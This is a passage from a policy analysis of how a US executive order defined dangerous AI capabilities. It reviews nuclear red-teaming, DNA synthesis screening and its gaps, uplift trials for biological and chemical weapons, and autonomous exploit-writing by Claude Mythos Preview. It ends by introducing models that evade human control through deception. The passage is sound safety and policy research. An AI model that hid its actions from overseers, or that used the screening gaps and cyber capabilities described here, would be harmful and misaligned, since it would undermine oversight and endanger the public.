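The difference is still one of degree. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported for those 2026 models. Some of those results depended on the company's internal test systems. Commercial secrecy can therefore prevent an independent check even where no law requires secrecy.

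NNSA has good reasons to keep some nuclear results secret. If it announced which questions a model had answered correctly, it would confirm to a weapons builder that those answers were right. If it announced that one model was especially helpful, people would know which model to use. But NNSA could probably reveal more about its methods without these dangers. It could disclose how many experts took part, whether they tested the model with its refusals removed, whether they compared it with an internet search, and whether the developer changed the model because of any result. A second national laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, and members of Congress with access to classified information could read both sets of results. The public would still have to trust others' judgment of the results, but would not have to rely only on the agency and the company that worked together on the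 tests.

### Testing in 2026

NNSA's partnership with Anthropic became uncertain early in 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. He gave them six months to phase it out. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. The statement left it unclear whether the red-teaming would continue. An instruction to "immediately cease" could cover testing a model for danger, even though that is different from using it for office work.

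The classifier depends less on the government because Anthropic runs it on its own traffic, but the company would need NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs as models and attackers change. In April 2026 Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The assessment's summary of catastrophic risks listed two weapons threats, the production of known chemical or biological weapons and the creation of new ones, and did not list nuclear weapons.

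The Energy Department's website still described a testing programme in November 2026, nearly two years after the order ended. The page, *What is Super Intelligence?*, uses "super intelligence" for what the department used to call AI. According to the page, the department is developing adversarial tests for CBRN threats and for cyber threats to the power grid, and is building testbeds where developers can try out new tools safely. Section 4.1(b) of the order covered largely the same subjects. The page does not name any model that the department has tested.

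## Biological weapons: synthesis screening, the National Academies study and later trials

The results of NNSA's nuclear tests are secret, but researchers have published a good deal about AI and biological weapons. The order also did more about biological weapons than about any other kind. Section 4.4 called for work on CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Most of its instructions concern biology alone, and they cover materials and data as well as AI models.

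The order does not explain this focus, but *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies study it commissioned, gives some likely reasons. Infectious diseases cross borders, so one release could do harm far from where it began. Deliberate and accidental outbreaks have been rare but could be catastrophic. Governments can't simply ban the tools and experiments that an attacker might use to make a pathogen harder to treat, because scientists also use them to develop vaccines. Another reason is practical. Governments closely guard the materials for a nuclear weapon, whereas companies sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories online. If AI makes biological knowledge easier to get, someone can still check who is buying what DNA.

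### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. Each is a chain of nucleotides, usually written as a sequence of letters. A customer sends a sequence to a synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with known "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the molecule.

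Some companies already did this voluntarily. Section 4.4(b), in the Federal Register text, set out four steps towards a national system:

1. OSTP would write a framework within 180 days. It would cover how to identify risky sequences, how to screen orders and customers, and how to report suspicious activity to the authorities.
2. NIST would work with the industry on technical specifications, secure databases of risky sequences, and ways to check that a company's screening met the standard.
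3. Within 180 days of the framework, agencies that fund life-science research would require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that followed it.
4. Homeland Security would develop a way to stress-test the screening, and then report the results to the White House every year.

The plan for synthesis screening was more complete than the reporting duty for AI companies, because section 4.4(b) provided for the government to test whether the safeguard worked. Section 4.2 only required developers to report the results of any tests they had run.

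The White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024. Companies had to look for sequences of concern in every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). They could choose their own screening software, and could exempt sequences that matched the list but posed no known risk. The framework also covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. The center explained that manufacturers of these machines were supposed to build in screening as good as the synthesis companies'.

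The framework bound suppliers only through this funding condition, so a supplier that sold only to private customers could ignore it. The condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025 to work supported by the National Science Foundation, the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, and other funders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

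By that date Trump had revoked Order 14110. The framework, a separate document, remained in place, but nine days after that date he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the call for legislation in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because it thought agencies needed clearer authority from Congress to regulate sales outside federally funded research.

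The replacement took much longer than planned. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, which Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News covered in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House finally issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The fullest account comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

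| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with federal life-science funding | The same group, including those who receive the money through another grantee |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | Software that NIST has verified |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own statement | Certification, with NIST testing suppliers and their software |
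| Benchtop machines | Makers should build in screening | The machine must refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Researchers who break the new rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

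The most important change is probably in who checks compliance. Under the 2024 framework, a researcher relied on a supplier's own statement that its screening worked. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move to verification real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science. He also doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding".

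Other experts worried about gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the 50-nucleotide limit might let someone avoid screening by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it, that many older benchtop machines remain in use, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, was more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may adopt American rules.

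The largest gap is still private customers. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rule most directly binds people who are among the least likely to misuse DNA. It helps against others only if suppliers screen everyone. Many may do so because running two systems is awkward, but they don't have to, and a supplier with no grant-funded customers has little reason to bear the cost. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation because responsible companies currently compete with others that skip the checks.

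AI may also weaken screening. A design tool might produce a harmful sequence too unlike any known one to trigger a warning. NIST has said that current screening tools might not detect such sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

### Checking the government's own data

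Section 4.7 dealt with federal data that people might use to train a dangerous model. American law generally favours publishing federal data in machine-readable form. The order kept that aim but warned that a harmless dataset may become risky when combined with other information. For example, combining a database of a virus's genetic sequences with records of how ill each strain made its victims could help a developer train a model to predict what makes the virus more dangerous.

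The Chief Data Officer Council, a body of federal data officials, had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews. Agencies then had 180 days to review every dataset in their inventories and deal with the most serious risks. The guidelines had to cover both CBRN weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but the instruction to deal with risks mentions only CBRN weapons.

If the council met its deadline of 26 July 2024, the agencies' reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. The reviews would have been hard even with more time, because a reviewer would have had to imagine how each dataset might combine with everything else on the internet and with data not yet published. The Homeland Security report's proposal to keep sensitive data out of training had the same difficulty.

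### What the National Academies committee found

Section 4.4(a)(ii) required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science. The study had to examine how AI could increase biosecurity risks, what dangers might come from training models on government biological data, and how AI could reduce the risks. The Defense Department could also add other concerns about AI and synthetic biology. The academies announced the finished report in March 2025 (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*).

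The committee studied tools trained on biological data and left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so its report can't be used to determine whether a chatbot lowers the barrier for non-experts, the order's main example of a CBRN risk. The committee also covered the small, specialised tools that section 3(k) excludes. It worked without classified information and did not try to estimate how likely an attack was.

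It assessed three possible misuses:

- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules.** Tools could already do this, and some of the designs might escape synthesis screening. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so the committee expected any harm to be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few specific features related to virulence. They could not model the whole interaction between a pathogen, its host and evolution, partly because there was too little data.
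- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It regarded this as the capability that would raise the risk of a pandemic most.

In all three cases someone would still have to make and test the design. The committee found that biological design tools do not necessarily make this easier, although better automated laboratories might.

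The committee's third finding, that no tool could design a new virus, needed updating within a year. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a small and very well-studied natural virus, so this is a long way from designing one that could cause a pandemic.

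The committee had expected change and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and the U.S. AI Safety Institute would watch for new data and capabilities and respond to them. For instance, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government would test whether models could use those links to design more harmful viruses. If a model could reliably produce a new working virus, the government would assess the danger of weapons. Watching data can give early warning because a developer usually needs a large dataset before training a model.

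The committee also urged the government to fund large, well-organised and publicly available biological datasets for AI. It thought that vaccine research and disease surveillance needed the data, and that too little good data existed for AI to learn from. Most of its recommendations on data were about making more of it available, whereas section 4.7 of the order directed agencies to look for data that might be too dangerous to release. Both positions are reasonable for most datasets, but they conflict over those that link a pathogen's genes to the harm it causes, which are also the ones the if-then strategy would monitor. The committee suggested weighing benefits against risks, which leaves the hard decisions to the people making that assessment.

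In a later chapter, the National Academies noted "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological design tools. Researchers have done more experiments on general chatbots.

### Do chatbots help beginners?

An uplift trial compares what people can do with and without an AI model. Early trials found little difference. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 per cent of the time. However, the trial was small and tested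 models from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet and served as a control group, although Gupta and colleagues list the trial among evaluations without one. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, average scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. If anything, the experts gained more, which does not fit well with a definition centred on non-experts.

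Models then improved quickly on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. Anthropic soon considered the test too easy for its own models.

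Anthropic also ran a small planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not concluded that it definitely was, and released it with stricter safeguards.

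The effect is even larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners worked on eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, beginners with language models also outscored experts who had only the internet.

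None of these studies included laboratory work. The largest trial that did is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. They used a harmless substitute to work on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The others had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

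The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

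Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that a huge effect was unlikely with those models, but it does not rule out a gain large enough to matter.

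The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had expected 40.4 per cent of the AI group, or about 31 people, to complete the core tasks, but only four did. The laboratory tasks were much harder than the researchers and the outside experts they consulted had predicted, which is reassuring about 2025. But with so few successes in either group, a trial of this size would probably not detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI made no difference.

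Newer models have had less testing of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Reflection of its Beam model. Participants planned how to reconstruct a virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without knowing which they had. Comparing Beam with another model instead of the internet measures what Beam would add to the tools people already have. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work. Reflection was only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

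### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

The written tests and the laboratory trial measure different things. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language and include the facts needed to answer them. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, mistakes that an expert would have been more likely to catch.

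People also did not use the models as effectively as they could have. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat beginners who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, but people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Better video and voice features in AI systems might narrow this gap, and automated laboratories might too, by doing some of the handling for the user.

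Another part of the difference is arithmetic. If a project has five steps and a beginner has a 60 per cent chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. This roughly doubles the number of people who finish, though most still fail. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that would mean about 6 successes against 13, a difference that could easily fall short of statistical significance. The steps in a real project are not independent, but the example shows why Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress. For 21 of the 22 stages they monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the stage.

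The evidence supports part of the claim in section 3(k). By 2026 there was good evidence that chatbots help beginners with knowledge and planning, and much weaker evidence that they help beginners complete the laboratory work. Substantial help with design alone could satisfy the definition's wording. Laboratory results matter more for judging the actual danger, but the best one comes from tests of models that are now well over a year old.

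The laboratory trial also supplied all the materials, so it could not test whether beginners could buy them, the step at which synthesis screening would stop some attempts. Screening becomes more valuable as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes work in which current models accurately guided users through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. A beginner might still fail with accurate guidance, but anyone who followed it would first have to order the DNA.

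### The thin evidence on chemical weapons

Almost all of this research concerns biology. The order grouped chemical weapons with biological ones, but did not create a chemical equivalent of synthesis screening or commission a separate study. The best-known chemical example is still the drug-discovery system that researchers used to design toxic molecules, which was a specialised tool operated by experts.

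The main public trial is by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans in the four CBRN fields, with about 140 people each for chemistry and biology. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing how the participants had produced them.

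The researchers counted the model as giving "material uplift" only if it improved a measure of quality by at least 10 per cent of that measure's range, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared in both new and revised plans.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction from the model | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
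| Experts' estimate of the chance of delivering the weapon or material | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |

In chemistry, experts rated the model's instruction highly, but the plans people wrote with it were scientifically no better than those written with a search engine. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' point that a capable answer does not necessarily add risk. The model's help in revising practical parts of the chemical plans, such as avoiding detection, came close to the threshold and might have counted under a less strict one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so experts could only guess at their chances of success.

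One trial of one company's model is limited evidence, and no public chemistry study is equivalent to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The evidence therefore does not show that chatbots substantially lower the barrier to chemical weapons, but it also gives little reason to dismiss the possibility.

The only clear uplift was in radiological weapons, which neither section 4.1(b) nor the interim testing list named, so a company that tested only what the interim list required would have missed it. After Amazon's team added safeguards and repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

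## Offensive cyber operations

The order's second category covers only some offensive cyber operations, a term that applies to almost any attack on a computer system. Section 3(k) describes only powerful operations that a model makes possible "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and only where the model could attack a wide range of targets.

### What the wording covers

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could abuse. An exploit is the code or input that abuses it, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, and the order's example requires both. It therefore leaves out a model that can exploit known flaws but not discover new ones. Such a model would still be very useful to an attacker, because many machines run for some time without the latest fixes.

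Attacks that need no software flaw also fall outside the example. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and fraud may not involve breaking into a computer. The Federal Register text mentions fraud in its opening list of social harms, next to bias and disinformation, and again in discussing consumer protection, but not in section 3(k).

Excluding phishing from the definition made sense. Writing a convincing email takes little skill, so a definition that included phishing would have covered nearly every large chatbot, and the government would have learned little about which models were unusually dangerous. However, a company that tested whether its model could help with scams probably didn't have to report the results.

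### Foreign customers of American clouds

Section 4.2(c) dealt with attackers abroad, relying on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing power to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information. Under section 4.2(d), they would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and record how each one paid and which internet addresses they used.

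Until Commerce decided which models could help with cyberattacks, the order used its general compute thresholds for models and clusters. Domestic developers had to report a large model or a large cluster, but foreign customers were reported only if both the model and the cluster were large. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided being reported by training for longer on a smaller cluster. The test would also have missed a small model trained mainly to attack computers.

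Commerce had proposed the rule by late January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). A finished rule would mainly have shown the government which foreign companies and states were building very large models on American hardware. It would have revealed little about ordinary criminals, who are much more likely to rent access to an existing model or download an open one than to train their own.

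### Critical infrastructure

By the end of January 2024, nine agencies had sent Homeland Security 17 assessments under section 4.3(a) of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The White House said the assessments ensured that the United States was "ahead of the curve" in integrating AI safely into vital services.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical of the assessments. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) compared them with six basic steps of risk assessment. All 17 listed uses of AI, and 16 fully covered ways to reduce the risks. Only one estimated how likely the risks were, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm. Without that combination, an electricity company can't tell whether to spend its money on stopping AI-written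 phishing emails or on replacing an unreliable AI tool in its control room.

The agencies pointed out that they had been given only 90 days. GAO put much of the blame on Homeland Security, whose instructions had not covered everything a risk assessment needs. The department agreed to improve them, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026. By then the Trump administration had paused related infrastructure policy for a review, and the department expected to finish in March 2027.

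In April 2024 Homeland Security also issued safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It wrote them with the Commerce Department, the sector agencies and independent regulators, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The guidelines divide the risks into three types.

| Type of risk | What happens | Does section 3(k)'s cyber example cover it? |
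|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Someone uses AI to plan, automate, improve or scale up a physical attack or cyberattack | Only if a model finds and exploits software flaws |
| Attacks targeting AI systems | Someone manipulates an AI system that infrastructure depends on | No |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | A badly planned or badly built AI system malfunctions, with no attacker involved | No |

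The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, sent these types to the sector agencies in December 2023, before they submitted their assessments, so the agencies used an existing scheme. CISA counted social engineering, the broader category of deception that includes phishing, as an attack using AI. An infrastructure operator who followed the guidelines would therefore have prepared for a common kind of attack that section 3(k) leaves out.

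The second and third types also have little to do with how capable a model is. A small, old model that adjusts the chemicals at a water plant could cause serious harm if someone tampered with it or if its makers had tested it badly. Such a model would have fallen below the order's parameter floor and its compute thresholds.

The order gave White House officials 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps towards making them mandatory, at least in part, through regulation. Counted from the guidelines' announcement on 29 April 2024, the deadline was 25 December, less than four weeks before the order's revocation. Homeland Security issued another framework for AI in infrastructure late in 2024, but its value still depended on companies choosing to adopt it. Secretary Mayorkas urged executives and developers to do so, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for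 Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

### The defensive pilots

Section 4.3(b) required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in the government's own software. Defense would work on national security systems and Homeland Security on the rest. Each had 180 days to complete a pilot project and 270 days to report its findings, including any flaws AI had helped fix.

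CISA ran the Homeland Security pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. It wanted to know whether security products that use AI, especially large language models, detect flaws better than products that don't. Its staff tried the products during security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* gives three findings:

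- AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, rather than a replacement for them.
- Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn the new tools, and the improvement could be negligible.
- The tools were sometimes unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

The published summary has no figures for flaws found or fixed, so outsiders can't judge how small the gain was. CISA also tested only products available by the end of 2023, so its findings are useful evidence about those products but a poor guide to later models.

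Even less is public about the Defense Department's pilot. In April 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said that all the 180-day tasks were complete, but said only that Defense had "made progress" on the pilot it was supposed to have finished. In July the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said that both departments had reported their findings, but gave no results from Defense.

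Both pilots were about defence. The order did not require a report on offensive cyber operations comparable to the one on CBRN threats, and the tests the White House later assigned to the National Security Agency were classified. As a result, no public report under the order had to explain what made an operation "powerful", or whether AI would help a criminal gang more than a foreign intelligence service.

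### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that closely fits the order's cyber example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and wrote many of the exploits for them, without human guidance.

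Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributed the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A company trying to build a better programming assistant could therefore end up with a model in the order's cyber category.

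The biggest change was in exploitation. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost always failed to exploit them on its own. In one experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The order's requirement of both discovery and exploitation therefore looks well chosen. On a strict reading, it would probably have excluded Opus 4.6 and included Mythos Preview, which is roughly where Anthropic decided to restrict access.

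Anthropic engineers without formal security training had also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a working exploit. The order mentions non-experts only in its CBRN example, but this suggests that AI can help them with cyberattacks too. But software engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and a few anecdotes are much weaker evidence than the controlled trials in biology.

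Outsiders could check only part of this at the time. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some of its findings, which would let others confirm later that it had not changed them. It also hired security professionals to review reports before sending them out. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 sampled reports.

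*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

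The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but that its performance against well-defended ones was unknown. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly expects automated attacks to be opportunistic and to exploit years of neglected security. Hospitals and small utilities may thus be at greater risk than the software companies that got the model first.

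### How big was the jump?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and its release had caused no disaster. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on discovery and exploitation separately.

It combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Several of the older benchmarks had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

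The evidence on discovering flaws was harder to interpret. Every benchmark for finding flaws in source code had become too easy to be useful, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. If organisations suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws, they will find more even with an older model.

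The maintainers of the open-source project curl had already searched its code heavily, reportedly with several AI tools, before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

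Some reports from users don't support even that advantage. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview alongside two other models, had a false alarm rate of about 30 per cent, though this fell once the company adapted the model to its systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Another firm, XBOW, found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical importance of its discoveries. People still had to check the results, which slows defenders more than attackers because defenders have to investigate every plausible warning, while attackers need only one flaw that works.

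The evidence supports section 3(k)'s cyber category more strongly than its CBRN category. By mid-2026, independent testers had watched a model carry out long attacks on simulated networks, whereas the best laboratory trial in biology had found no significant benefit to beginners. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal cyber risk of open models to be low, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. The jump in exploitation is a reason to revisit that judgment, especially once open models catch up.

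### The same skill in defenders' hands

The order treated AI that finds software flaws as both useful and dangerous. Section 4.3(b) asked two departments to run a pilot project to develop AI that could find flaws in government software, while section 3(k), which defined "dual-use foundation model", treated the ability to find and exploit flaws as a danger. A very successful pilot might have produced a tool that came close to meeting that definition.

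A threshold that required exploitation as well as discovery would still catch some of the best defensive tools. Defenders mostly want to find flaws and fix them, but they use exploits to do this too. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Its partners also used the model to see how several minor flaws could combine into a serious one, so that they knew which to fix first.

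*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay by a co-author of the Epoch AI review, argues that finding vulnerabilities will eventually favour defenders, while exploiting them mostly favours attackers. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers find and fix ten, an attacker who finds ten of the original 100 at random can expect nine to be usable. If AI helps the developers fix 90, the attacker can expect only one.

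This works only if people install the fixes, and the essay predicts a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 because they will do so slowly. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to win in the end, though they concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. They compare AI with fuzzers, which attackers could use but which became a standard part of defence. The comparison is encouraging, but a fuzzer only helps someone find a flaw, and Mythos Preview can also write the exploit.

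Anthropic responded by restricting who could use the model. It first gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. By June, roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access, with fewer filters blocking risky requests, for security professionals who pass its checks.

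Selecting users deals with the dual-use problem better than a capability threshold can, because the same model can be dangerous or useful depending on who uses it. But it left a private company to decide whose software got protected first, and most organisations had to wait. It also works only while the model's weights stay private.

A capability threshold hardly hinders defenders if crossing it only requires filing a report, as under Order 14110. A ban or a long delay would have kept the best tools from defenders as well as attackers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a classified cyber threshold but makes early government access to models voluntary, according to Tenable's *The June 2026 AI Executive Order*. The order also led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, which *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes.

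## Evasion of human control

The order's first two categories cover people who use an AI model to help them obtain a weapon or break into computers. The third covers a danger that can arise even when nobody wants to do harm. A company might give a model an ordinary task, and the model might conceal what it is doing from the people responsible for it. Refusing dangerous requests and checking customers, the usual defences against misuse, don't help when both the request and the customer are harmless.

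### Who evades whom

In the Federal Register text, Section 3(k)(iii) covers a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", but it does not specify who evades that control or oversight.

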